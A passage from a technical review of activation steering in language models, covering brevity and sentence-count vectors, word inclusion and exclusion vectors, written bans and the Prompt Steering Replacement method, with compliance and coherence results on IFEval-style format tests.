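The model writes fewer sentences, each about as long as before. It also writes a different story each time. The hero is an artist called Alex at strength 0, an artist called Leo at 5 and a girl called Lila at 20. At 40, the answer is a single sentence and over 90% shorter, but it is still relevant because it includes the dream, a fight and the superpower.

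The word count falls unevenly. Doubling the strength from 5 to 10 removes 11% of the words, and doubling it again removes 60%. A user could guess from this table that a 150-word answer needs a strength between 10 and 20, but would have to find the value by trial, and it might not work for the next prompt. Across 50 prompts, stronger steering shortened the answers, but their lengths still varied at any one strength.

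The verbosity vector lengthened answers on the same 50 prompts, again by more at greater strength. Longer answers are harder to interpret, because a model that gets stuck also produces a lot of text. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), which steers the length of written-out reasoning, takes the median length of successful outputs only and counts failures separately, because steering towards verbosity can cause more failures and the failed outputs can be unusually long. Too much strength can also ruin short answers. In *Who is In Charge?* (2025), which tests conflicting word limits, a steered answer became noticeably shorter at strength 7 and incoherent by 10.

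Much of the later work on length concerns reasoning, where every extra step takes computing time. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) builds its vector from pairs of verbose and concise solutions. It reports that steering shortens reasoning without reducing accuracy, and that different tasks share a direction for verbosity. *S3-CoT* (2026) looks for a length direction in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and two reasoning models, and uses it to sample reasoning of different lengths. These papers make it more plausible that a general direction for length exists in models other than Phi-3. However, they aim to shorten reasoning, which is easier than meeting a numerical limit.

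### Adding brevity to an upper limit

To test the combination, Stolfo and colleagues added "Answer using at most n sentences" to 200 new base queries, with n from 1 to 5. They ran each prompt with and without the brevity vector, which they applied at layer 12 with $c = 20$ for every limit. They counted the sentences with a standard language-processing program. Adding the vector significantly increased compliance at all five limits.

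The gains appear in a bar chart with a scale from 50% to 90%, without exact numbers, but the significance test, an exact McNemar test, sets a minimum. On 200 prompts, the vector had to rescue at least eight answers if it broke none, a gain of four percentage points. If it broke ten, it had to rescue at least 27, a gain of 8.5 points.

There is reason to expect few breakages. Write $L_0$ for the number of sentences with the text alone and $L_c$ for the number with the vector added. A breakage under an upper limit requires

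$$L_0 \le n < L_c,$$

which means that the brevity vector must have made the answer longer. This can happen, since the movie plot gained a sentence between strengths 5 and 10, but it should be uncommon at strength 20. An upper limit therefore suits a brevity vector very well. The limit allows any shorter answer, and the vector pushes towards shorter answers.

The vector adds the full 20 whether the limit is one sentence or five. This push doesn't shrink as the written instruction takes effect, unlike the push in the format tests.

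It is less clear how much the written number contributes once the vector is present. At strength 20, with no limit in the prompt, the movie plot had three sentences, so it would have passed at n = 3, 4 or 5. The experimenters don't report how often the vector alone would have met the limits on the 200 queries. The test shows that the brevity vector helps Phi-3 stay within a written limit, but a stricter written limit, such as at most four sentences when the real limit is five, might have done the same, and they don't compare the two.

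### The cost in completeness

Shorter answers leave things out, which lowers their quality score. Stolfo and colleagues scored 100 of the outputs from the upper-limit test. Written limits lowered quality on their own, and tighter limits lowered it more. The brevity vector also lowered quality, with or without a written limit. Stolfo and colleagues consider this drop reasonable compared with the effect of the written limits.

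The paper acknowledges that the two losses are not directly comparable. It averages the loss from steering over all five limits but shows the loss from the text separately for each limit. The steering strength of 20 also doesn't correspond to any particular number of sentences. When the written limit and the vector are used together, the loss from steering adds to the loss from the text.

Some of this loss has no benefit. If the written instruction alone produces a good five-sentence answer under a limit of five, adding the vector may cut it to three. Both answers pass, but the shorter one has less information. One could avoid this by first generating the answer without the vector and steering only if it is too long. Sentences are easy to count, so the check would take little compute, although each failure would require a second answer.

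### Exact targets

An exact target removes the advantage that brevity has under an upper limit, because an answer can now be too short. A breakage needs only

$$L_0 = n \quad\text{and}\quad L_c \ne n,$$

so shortening a correct answer by one sentence is enough. Suppose a model that should write four sentences writes three in 10% of its answers, four in 55%, five in 25% and six in 10%, and that steering removes exactly one sentence from every answer. In this invented example, the two kinds of limit give opposite results:

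| Demand | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|
| At most four sentences | 65% | 90% |
| Exactly four sentences | 55% | 25% |

For exact length targets, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the general brevity vector with a separate vector for each sentence count n, computed from instructions such as "Answer using n sentences". They added each vector to prompts that contained the same instruction, using the same model, layer and strength as before. Compliance rose significantly for targets of one to four sentences, but not for five.

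The success at n = 1 is weak evidence of exact control, because an answer can't have fewer than one sentence, so "exactly one" means the same as "at most one". At n = 2, an answer can be too short only by having one sentence. Answers have the most room to fall short at n = 5, the only target without a significant gain. This is what one would expect if the vectors mostly shorten answers, although a single non-significant result could have other causes.

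The length distributions are more encouraging for exact control. Under "at most 5 sentences", the brevity vector shifts the whole distribution towards shorter answers while avoiding very short ones, according to the paper. An answer of three or four sentences meets that limit but wouldn't meet a requirement for exactly five. When the four-sentence vector is combined with the matching written instruction, the distribution has a sharper peak at four. A vector that removed one sentence from every answer wouldn't have this effect unless most answers had been one sentence too long.

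Two explanations fit the sharper peak. The vector may contain the number four, or at least strengthen whatever the model derives from the number in the prompt. Or it may mostly shorten answers that are too long, while the written number keeps four-sentence answers at four. The overlap between the differences for three, four and five sentences favors the second explanation, as does a result in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025). That paper keeps the length instruction in the prompt while steering, and uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations down into many separate features. Some of the same features are among the most active whether the target is one, two or three sentences.

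Testing prompts and vectors that specify different lengths could distinguish between the explanations. If the prompt asked for four sentences and the experimenters added the vector for two, two-sentence answers would show that the vector encodes a specific length, whereas if answer lengths still peaked at four, that would show that the number comes from the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues report only pairs with matching lengths.

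### When the prompt states a precise length

*Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly how the written number and the intervention interact. Models shortened news sentences under three prompts. The first gave no length, the second gave the number of tokens to delete, and the third also gave the original length and the number of tokens to keep. The target was always the length of a reference summary.

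They first found that a small network could use the second layer's attention output at each step to predict how many tokens the model had written so far, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation explained) of up to 0.99. They then examined the 5,120 individual numbers, or units, in that output in Llama-2-13B-Chat. The best single unit had an $R^2$ of 0.11 when the prompt gave no length and 0.38 with the most detailed prompt, so a more precise written instruction made single units track the length of the output more closely.

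Their intervention multiplies the units that best track length by a constant at every output token, whereas a steering vector is added to the activations. Positive factors such as 5 or 10 generally shortened the summaries and negative ones lengthened them, but this depended on the prompt. With the most detailed prompt, changing a single unit was enough for a consistent effect. With the other two prompts, positive factors didn't shorten the summaries at all. So besides supplying a number, the written instruction seems to have activated the units through which the intervention worked.

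Yet the intervention didn't make the model hit the number. In one example, the reference summary has 9 words, and the model wrote 7 without any scaling:

| Factor | Words in the summary |
|---|---|
| −10 | 19 |
| −5 | 10 |
| 1 (no change) | 7 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 |

Multiplying the selected units by −5 overshot the target length, and multiplying them by −10 restored most of the original sentence. Applying the same factors to the units that tracked length worst changed nothing, which is good evidence that the selected units matter.

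After Moon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the task, the detailed prompt alone produced summaries very close to the intended length. Large scaling factors then moved the lengths away from the target and reduced the summaries' overlap with the references. Before fine-tuning, the same kind of scaling had improved the overlap because the lengths still needed correcting. Steering towards shorter or longer output can therefore correct a consistent length error, but it introduces one when the written instruction already works.

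Human raters saw little benefit from shortening for either model. With a factor of 10 and the detailed prompt, the untrained model's conciseness rating stayed at 3.59 out of 5, while its informativeness rating fell from 3.70 to 3.63. The fine-tuned model's conciseness rating rose from 3.46 to 3.47, and its informativeness rating fell from 3.31 to 3.19. These changes are small and based on 100 summaries in each setting, but they suggest that making an already short summary shorter does not improve it.

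The method also works in fewer models than the brevity vector. Without fine-tuning, it failed in models with grouped-query attention, a design in which parts of the attention mechanism share some computations. Moon and colleagues count Phi-3 among these models, but the brevity vector shortened Phi-3's answers without any training. The failure therefore seems to come from scaling a few selected units in an early layer, not from a general difficulty in steering length in such models.

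Methods designed for exact lengths give the model a way to count. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt with countdown markers and explicit counting rules, and reports about 99% compliance with exact word counts in English and character counts in Chinese, including for passages of several hundred tokens. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) uses an external counter to insert the current length at the end of each sentence, and trains models on examples that include these counts. Both methods update the length information as the answer grows. The length vectors of Stolfo and colleagues have the same effect at every sentence, so the model has to keep count by some other means.

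## Including and excluding particular words

A single brevity vector could work for every sentence limit because the prompt supplied the number. But a general vector for "include a certain word" wouldn't specify which word, so Stolfo and colleagues made a separate vector for each word and tested the vectors on Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 2B.

### A vector for each word

To make the vector for "fish", they draw 20 base queries at random and add a request such as "please include the word fish in your response", in varying phrasings. The vector is again the average difference at the last input token between the prompts with and without the request. The queries often have nothing to do with fish, which helps because questions about seafood would put something about fish into the residual stream even without the request, and the subtraction would remove it. The same queries also work for any word.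 A program can make the vector on the fly when a user names a new word, because the model only has to read 40 short prompts, without writing any answers.

The test prompts come from IFEval, where many prompts name several words. The experimenters split these into prompts with one word each, which gave 86 for inclusion and 117 for exclusion. Adding the vector made both models include the requested word more often, with and without the written request. None of these four gains was significant at the 1% level, but the test could easily have missed a real effect, because reaching that level takes at least eight rescues, or nine percentage points on 86 prompts.

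Constant steering is also poorly suited to inclusion, because a requested word has to appear only once but the vector keeps promoting it after the model has used it. The automatic check does not penalize any resulting repetition, since one occurrence is enough to pass.

### Why a ban produces the wrong vector

For exclusion, the experimenters first did the obvious thing and computed vectors from instructions like "ensure the word fish does not appear in the answer". They then listed the tokens that these vectors promote, as they had for the format vectors. The matrix behind such a list holds one vector $\mathbf{w}_t$ for each token $t$, and the token's score is the product of $\mathbf{w}_t$ and the final residual stream. Adding $c\,\mathbf{u}$ to that stream changes the score by

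$$\Delta s_t = c\,\mathbf{w}_t^{\mathrm T}\mathbf{u}.$$

Computing $\mathbf{w}_t^{\mathrm T}\mathbf{u}$ for every token and sorting the results shows which tokens a vector promotes. If the product for "fish" were 0.05, a strength of 60 would raise its score by 3, which would multiply its odds relative to a token with an unchanged score by $e^3$, or about 20.

These are the tokens at the top of the list for nine exclusion vectors from layer 30 of Phi-3, leaving out near-duplicates:

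| Word to avoid | Tokens that the vector promotes |
|---|---|
| books | books, Books, book, engl |
| congress | Congress, parlament, Legisl |
| Europe | European, europé, Europe |
| urbanization | urban, Urban, urb, rural |
| chromosomes | chrom, engl, genom, Zob |
| water vapor | water, Water, agua |
| fish | fish, Fish, aqu, marine |
| adult | youth, Youth, Child, Children |
| hypothesis | instead, engl, invece, Instead |

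The first seven vectors promote the forbidden word, a piece of it or a closely related word. Adding one of them to a prompt that contains the ban would work against the written instruction, a conflict that other experimenters have created on purpose. The two exceptions are the vector for "adult", which promotes words for young people, and the vector for "hypothesis", which promotes "instead" in English and Italian, which would fit a search for a substitute. The nine words are selected examples, so they don't show how common such exceptions are.

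The cause is probably the way the vectors are built. A prompt with the ban differs from the plain query in two respects: it mentions the word, and it forbids it. All 20 pairs have both differences, so averaging can't separate them. Write $\mathbf{m}$ for the effect of mentioning the word and $\mathbf{a}$ for the effect of asking for it, and assume for simplicity that forbidding a word has exactly the opposite effect to asking for it:

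$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{include}} = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{exclude}} = \mathbf{m} - \mathbf{a}.$$

Suppose that $\mathbf{m}$ raises the score of "fish" by 3 and $\mathbf{a}$ raises it by 2. The inclusion vector raises the score by 5, and the exclusion vector still raises it by 1, because the ban cancels only part of what the mention adds. To fix this, Stolfo and colleagues subtracted the inclusion vector, which in this example lowers the score by 5.

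The results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) fit this account. Researchers asked models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the activations matched a vector for that word. In every model tested, the match was weaker with "don't think about" than with "think about", but still above the baseline.

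Subtracting the inclusion vector also removes the effect of mentioning the word, which might discourage harmless related words such as "marine". Subtracting it from the exclusion vector would avoid this by leaving only $-2\mathbf{a}$, but the experimenters compare just the two simpler methods.

The vocabulary lists alone can't prove that exclusion vectors fail in practice, because they leave out the processing between layer 30 and the output, and the experimenters steer at earlier layers. The second piece of evidence is a comparison on validation questions with Phi-3. Subtracting inclusion vectors consistently gave higher compliance than adding exclusion vectors, and a better balance between compliance and degenerate output. The comparison shows which method is better but not why. It also doesn't show that adding an exclusion vector is worse than not steering, since a vector that helped only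 a little would still do worse than subtracting an inclusion vector.

On the 117 test prompts, subtracting the inclusion vector reduced the use of forbidden words in both models, with and without the written ban. The reduction was significant in every case except Phi-3 with the ban in the prompt, so the evidence that steering reinforces a written ban comes mainly from Gemma 2 2B. Even for Gemma, McNemar's test doesn't account for the fact that prompts split from the same IFEval query share most of their text and may pass or fail together.

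### The forbidden "step"

In one test, the model must give the steps to document something in SAP, a business software package, without using the word "step". With only the written instruction, the model writes a guide and then adds "By following these steps, you can create comprehensive". When the experimenters also subtract the inclusion vector for "step", the sentence becomes "By following this comprehensive guide, you can create a well-structured". Steering corrects the failure here even though the case is fairly difficult, since the question itself contains "steps" and guides of this kind use the word constantly.

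IFEval checks only whether the banned word appears, so a guide that says "stage" instead of "step" throughout would pass, and so would a refusal. The lines that the paper prints from the failed answer contain "steps", which a search for the letters "step" would count as a violation but a whole-word search would not. The written ban is also unclear about whether "steps" is allowed.

### Choosing the strength

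The formula that set the steering strength for format instructions sometimes gave a value too weak to make the model include a word, especially in Gemma 2 2B. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that requests the model ignored weaken the average. The problem is worse for words than for format because the strength of the request's signal depends on how well the word fits the query. For example, "fish" fits more easily into a recipe than into a letter about tax.

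They therefore took the formula's average as a guide and tried several fixed strengths near and above it, from 40 to 100 for Phi-3 and from 60 to 120 for Gemma. They chose among these by compliance and perplexity, as they had chosen layers for format:

| Model and task | Layer | Formula's average | Chosen strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, inclusion | 26 | 42 | 40 |
| Gemma 2 2B, inclusion | 24 | 74 | 80 |
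| Phi-3, exclusion | 28 | 52 | −100 |
| Gemma 2 2B, exclusion | 22 | 55 | −120 |

The search hardly changed the strength for inclusion, even though the formula had seemed too weak for that task. The main correction there may be that a fixed push doesn't shrink as the written request takes effect. For exclusion, the search roughly doubled the strength and, in both models, chose the largest value it tried, so an even stronger push might have scored higher.

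The validation questions may explain the difference. GPT-4o wrote 276 pairs of a question and a word likely to appear in the answer. Likely words are easy to include and hard to avoid, so these pairs favor weak steering for inclusion and strong steering for exclusion. They give little evidence of how much steering an unrelated word would need. As with format, the test answers can also be longer than the validation answers, which gives the model more chances to use a forbidden word.

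Stronger exclusion lowers the quality of the output. In Phi-3, the experimenters raised the strength of the subtraction in steps from 0 to 150. Compliance rose and the quality score gradually fell, whether or not the prompt contained the ban. With the ban, compliance was already higher at the start, so steering could improve it less. A user who has written the ban should therefore probably steer less strongly than one who relies on the vector alone.

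At the strengths used in the main tests, steering for single words lowered quality only slightly on average. The largest average drop in Phi-3's quality score was about 0.03, when steering to include a word without the written request. Most individual scores in the inclusion tests changed by less than 0.25 in either direction, but a few changed by more than 0.4. A single word usually takes up little of an answer, whereas an instruction to use capitals or be brief affects all of it.

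### What a written ban does inside the model

Written bans on a word or topic may backfire. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes how naming a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even if the prompt forbids it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports the same effect and traces it to a few attention heads in the middle layers that amplify the forbidden word.

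*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses a word it was told not to use. Each of the 2,500 prompts has an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and the instruction forbids that word. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. The ban raised the word's probability on 27% of the prompts where the model failed and 13% of those where it succeeded, or about one prompt in six overall. Most failures therefore occur because the ban lowers the word's probability too little, not because it raises it.

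Rana also compared failures and successes among the prompts with the most probable words. Without the ban, the word's average probability was 0.94 in failures and 0.93 in successes. With the ban, it was 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes, partly because failures are defined as cases where the word stayed probable. The groups diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. When Rana replaced the residual stream in the last layers with the one from the run without the ban, the word's probability rose again in the successes, by up to 0.38.

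A successful ban seems to work by changing the late residual stream, and Phi-3's exclusion vectors also act late, at layer 28 of 32. Modest steering might make some failed bans succeed. A probability of 0.86 for the banned word means odds of about six to one, so lowering the word's logit by 2 would bring its probability below one half. But Rana didn't steer the model, so this is a guess.

Even a successful ban leaves the word's meaning in the activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect a concept in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and looked only at answers that avoided it. The classifiers detected a forbidden concept more strongly than one the prompt never mentioned. At the last token, this difference peaked at layer 3 and then faded. Phi-3's exclusion vectors also come from the last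 token, yet they still promote the word at layer 30. This may be because the vectors are averaged over prompts that include some on which the ban would fail, but the two studies also use different models and measures.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with other ways to stop a model from using particular words. The researchers had Gemma 3 4B play 194 Italian cards from Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. To steer the model, they used features from a sparse autoencoder. They ran the model on the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by each forbidden word, picked the feature that responded most strongly to that word, and steered the model away from that feature. The remedy for Phi-3 also took a word's direction from a sentence about a ban and then reversed it. The researchers counted words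 with the same stem as violations, so "steps" would break a ban on "step".

| Method | Descriptions that follow the rules |
|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% |
| Steering without a written ban | 55.7% |
| Written ban | 91.2% |
| Blocking the tokens | 98.5% |

Steering is again a poor substitute for written instructions, and Candussio and colleagues didn't test the two together. People guessed the word from 31% of the steered descriptions and 23% of those written under a ban, which suggests that steering left more useful content in the descriptions. The comparison is loose because the researchers steered only Gemma but had both Gemma and a second model write under the ban.

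Blocking, which sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero, did best on compliance and on guessing, at 38%. For a short list of words, it is therefore a stronger alternative to steering than the written ban is. But it can be crude. When one card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including ordinary prepositions and articles, because "per" and "la" are common Italian words.

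## Steering that learns to imitate the prompt

A constant steering vector has the same strength at every token, so an inclusion vector keeps promoting a word that the answer already contains. Heyman and Vandeputte asked whether a written instruction works the same way. They measured how an instruction changes the activations at each token of an answer, then trained a small add-on to reproduce those changes. Combined with the written instruction, their best-performing single-layer version raised compliance with format constraints by 7 to 24 percentage points, more than the difference-in-means vectors achieved in any of the same four models.

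### A written instruction as an intervention

The measurement compares two runs of the model on the same answer. Let $x$ be the base query, $x'$ the query with the instruction, and $y'$ the answer that the model wrote to $x'$. The experimenters feed $y'$ to the model twice, once after $x'$ and once after $x$, and record the activation $\mathbf{A}$ of each answer token at a given layer. The effect of the instruction at token $i$ is

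$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i = \mathbf{A}(x', y'_{\le i}) - \mathbf{A}(x, y'_{\le i}).$$

The answer has the same words in both runs, so the difference comes from the prompt alone. Stolfo and colleagues do the same subtraction, but only at the last token of the input, and assume the result applies throughout the answer. The new measurement can check that assumption.

Heyman and Vandeputte ran it on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with instructions to be evil, to flatter the user or to make things up. The length of $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i$ varied widely from token to token. In flattering answers from Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction had the strongest effect at the boundaries between sentences and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery, and almost no effect at many other tokens.

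The effect also varied with depth. Layers where the instruction added almost nothing beyond the first few tokens of the question alternated with layers where it acted more broadly. Earlier researchers had found the best single layer for steering each trait by trial. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, that layer was the last one with a large contribution from the instruction or the one right after it. Measuring the instruction's contribution at each layer might therefore replace some of the trial and error in choosing where to steer.

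The token-by-token analysis covers only personality traits. Format constraints could look quite different, since an instruction to use capitals affects nearly every token, while one to end with a set phrase mostly affects the end of the response.

### Learning where to push

A constant vector would reproduce the instruction's effect exactly if every $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i$ had the same direction and length, but the measured lengths differ. Heyman and Vandeputte keep the shared direction as an approximation and let the length depend on the activation at each token. This dependence is plausible because the answer tokens get their information about the instruction through attention, and how strongly a token attends to the instruction depends on its own activation.

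Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), changes each activation as follows:

$$\mathbf{A}'_i = \mathbf{A}_i + \alpha\,\lambda(\mathbf{A}_i)\,\mathbf{z}, \qquad \lambda(\mathbf{A}_i) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{A}_i \cdot \mathbf{w} + b).$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is an overall strength, fixed at 1 for the format tests. The vector $\mathbf{w}$ and the number $b$ form a probe, a small linear model applied to the activation. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With $b = -4$, for example, a token whose product $\mathbf{A}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}$ is 10 gets a strength of 6, and a token whose product is 3 is not steered. Training sets $\mathbf{z}$, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ separately for each constraint.

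The formula of Stolfo and colleagues, $c = \bar z - \mathbf{x}'^{\mathrm T}\mathbf{u}$, is a special case without the ReLU, in which $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{u}$, $\mathbf{w} = -\mathbf{u}$ and $b = \bar z$. Its strength also varies between tokens, but it is always greatest where the activation's projection on the steering direction is smallest. PSR learns a separate direction for the probe, so it can steer strongly at the start of a sentence and not at all in the middle, whatever the projections on the steering vector. The ReLU also prevents negative steering strengths, which could undo part of a written instruction's effect.

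The single-layer version must produce the instruction's whole effect by steering at one layer. The all-layer version has a vector and a probe at every layer, each working on activations that earlier layers have already changed. For the single-layer tests on IFEval, Heyman and Vandeputte used the layers that had worked best for Stolfo and colleagues. Their list has a layer for every constraint in every model, even where the earlier search had rejected every layer. PSR therefore steers on some prompts where the older method does not, which may account for part of its advantage.

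There are two training objectives, both computed on the plain prompt $x$ followed by the answer $y'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{activations}} = \sum_{l}\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{A}^{\text{steered}}_{l,i} - \mathbf{A}^{\text{text}}_{l,i}\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{outputs}} = -\sum_i \log p_{\text{steered}}(y'_i \mid x, y'_{<i}).$$

The first objective, shown here without its averaging constants, is to match the steered activations to those under the written instruction, at the steered layer and all later ones. The second is to make the steered model assign a high probability to the answer, with no condition on the activations. The experimenters add a penalty to keep the probe from giving every token a strength of zero.

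The training answers are ones that followed the written instruction. The experimenters have the model answer each prompt with the instruction included, then discard the answers that fail the IFEval check. Next, they discard answers rated below half the maximum for coherence, but if fewer than 20 would remain, they keep the 20 most coherent answers that passed the check. In their lay summary, Heyman and Vandeputte argue that PSR can in principle outperform prompting on average because it learns from the cases where prompting succeeds.

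### Compliance with format constraints

The experimenters used the same four models and prompts as the earlier format tests. The table gives results for the single-layer version trained on outputs. Each cell shows the compliance rate as a percentage, followed by coherence out of 100.

| Model | Vector only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 62.8 / 89.1 | 72.5 / 84.6 | 89.8 / 82.2 |
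| Gemma 2 2B | 54.9 / 89.5 | 66.8 / 88.6 | 83.2 / 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 / 87.6 | 61.8 / 81.5 | 85.5 / 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.1 / 95.5 | 85.7 / 94.8 | 93.1 / 94.6 |

Adding the vector to the written instruction removes between 49% and 63% of the failures, after subtracting any new ones. The largest gain is in Mistral, where difference in means had barely helped.

The vector alone also comes much closer to the written instruction than before. In Mistral, the vector slightly outperforms the instruction, and its answers are more coherent. But in Gemma 2 9B, which follows written instructions best, the vector is still almost 20 points behind.

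The loss of coherence ranges from 0.2 points in Gemma 2 9B to 6 in Mistral. Phi-3 scores higher on both compliance and coherence than it did with difference-in-means steering and text. Mistral complies more than it did with the older method, but its coherence is about five points lower. The ratings may also miss some of the damage, because the judge's instructions allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it is coherent. The experimenters report only averages, not how many responses broke down.

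These gains do not follow directly from the training, because the experimenters train PSR only on prompts without the instruction, where it has to supply the entire effect. When the prompt contains the instruction, the probe reads activations that the text has already shifted, and its training included no such activations. If the steering strength $\lambda$ stays high on these prompts, the model gets the instruction's effect roughly twice. If $\lambda$ falls, the vector mostly adds what the text does not supply. Measuring $\lambda$ with the instruction present would show which happens.

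### Why one direction cannot hold a number

Like difference in means, PSR uses the same vector for every value of an argument, such as the number of sections. Its probe could learn that a heading belongs at a certain point, but it cannot recover a number that isn't in the prompt.

Excluding the five types with arguments raises compliance with the vector alone in all four models:

| Model | Vector only | Text only | Both |
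|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 69.7 | 67.6 | 88.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.7 | 67.8 | 90.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.6 | 63.4 | 86.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.3 | 85.4 | 96.6 |

The vector now outperforms the written instruction in Phi-3 as well as in Mistral. The all-layer version trained on outputs outperforms it in Phi-3 (78.8%), Gemma 2 2B (77.6%) and Mistral (68.7%). In Gemma 2 9B, that version reaches 78.1%, still below the written instruction.

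The two tables together allow an estimate for the excluded types, provided that the averages cover 13 types, with language counting as one. This is more likely than the alternative of a separate entry for each of the 14 languages. With separate entries, the coherence of Phi-3's text-only answers on the argument types would have to be about 106 out of 100. The estimates for 13 types are:

| Model | Vector only | Text only | Both |
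|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 52 | 80 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 46 | 65 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 47 | 59 | 83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56 | 86 | 88 |

The vector alone produces much lower compliance than the text in every model, as expected when it lacks the number. It still passes about half the time, perhaps because some constraints accept a range of answers. For instance, an IFEval constraint requires at least a certain number of highlighted sections, so a vector that produces many of them will often pass. When the prompt also states the argument, adding the vector raises compliance in all four models, though only by a point or so in Gemma 2 9B. Similarly, in the length tests, a general brevity vector helped the model obey a limit that only the text specified.

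### Matching outputs or matching activations

With single-layer steering, training on outputs gave better compliance than training on activations in every model. The gap was widest without the written instruction, where training on outputs gave 62.8% compliance in Phi-3 and 62.7% in Mistral, compared with 29.3% and 22.3% for training on activations. This may seem odd, since matching the activations exactly would reproduce everything the instruction does.

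The trouble is that PSR can move the activations along only one direction per layer. Let $\mathbf{z}$ have length one and let $\theta_i$ be the angle between it and the instruction's effect $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i$. At the steered layer, a push of strength $\lambda_i$ leaves an error of

$$\lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i - \lambda_i\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 = \lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i\rVert^2\sin^2\theta_i + \left(\lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i\rVert\cos\theta_i - \lambda_i\right)^2.$$

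The best choice of strength removes the second term but leaves the first. If the cosine is 0.9, 19% of the original squared error remains. If it is 0.2, 96% remains, so even the best push barely reduces the error. Heyman and Vandeputte saw a similar pattern for several instruction types, where the activation error barely fell during training. They conclude that one direction cannot capture the prompt's effect in those cases.

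Training on outputs avoids the problem because many different activations can lead to the same words. Making an opening bracket more likely than "Sure" may be enough to start a JSON answer, even if the rest of the residual stream is very different from what the written instruction produces. The vector then has the same effect on the answer as the instruction, but researchers can learn less from it about how the instruction works.

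For personality traits, where one direction seems to fit better, the ranking reverses. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the strength of each method until its answers were as coherent as those under a written instruction, and had a language model rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the trait. The single-layer version trained on activations scored 66.8, 74.7 and 60.9 in the two Llama models and Qwen, against 52.6, 45.0 and 59.1 for the version trained on outputs.

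With steering at all layers, training on activations gave scores of 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9, slightly above the written instruction in the Llama models and 12.3 points above it in Qwen. The same version also beat prompting on AxBench, which tests steering towards 500 concepts each in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Out of a maximum of 2, it scored 0.871 in the 2B model, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 in the 9B model, against 1.075. However, the part of the score that measures relevance to the question fell from 1.76 to 1.43 in the 2B model. None of these trait and concept tests used the vector and the written instruction together.

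Training on outputs also has a less consistent advantage for format when steering covers all layers. In Gemma 2 9B with the written instruction present, all-layer PSR trained on outputs reached 87.6% compliance and a coherence of 80.0, while training on activations gave 92.4% compliance and a coherence of 93.5. The single-layer version trained on outputs avoids this loss, so it would be a sensible default for format.

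### Filtered successes or token-specific strength

Unlike the older vectors, PSR uses only successful answers, learns its direction by training instead of averaging, and sets a strength for each token. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained constant vectors on the same filtered answers with the same objectives, so comparing these with PSR isolates the effect of the per-token strength. The table gives compliance when the written instruction is present, for single-layer vectors trained on outputs and all-layer vectors trained on activations.

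| Model | Text only | One layer, constant | One layer, PSR | All layers, constant | All layers, PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 78.9 | 89.8 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 74.2 | 83.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 76.2 | 68.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 91.5 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 92.4 |

At a single layer, token-specific strength adds 10.9 points in Phi-3, 9.0 in Gemma 2 2B, 7.9 in Mistral and 1.6 in Gemma 2 9B. Filtering cannot explain these gains, because both methods use the same answers. But the constant vector provides two thirds of PSR's gain in Mistral and more than three quarters in Gemma 2 9B. Some of that share may well come from the filtering, but it could also come from the training objective or from steering on more constraints. The experimenters would have needed to train a version on unfiltered answers to tell, and they did not.

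The comparison may somewhat understate how well constant vectors can work. Suppose one token in a ten-token answer needs a push of 20 and the rest need none. The constant that minimises the squared error is the average, 2, which is far too weak for the one token that matters. Training on outputs also favours a weak vector, because a strong push at the other nine tokens would make the correct words less likely. Fixing $\alpha = 1$ then keeps these vectors weak. In the trait tests, the experimenters did tune the strength, and at a coherence of 80 PSR still scored 10 to 12 points higher than a constant vector trained on activations. This makes it more credible that token-specific strength has a real benefit for traits, but it isn't evidence about format.

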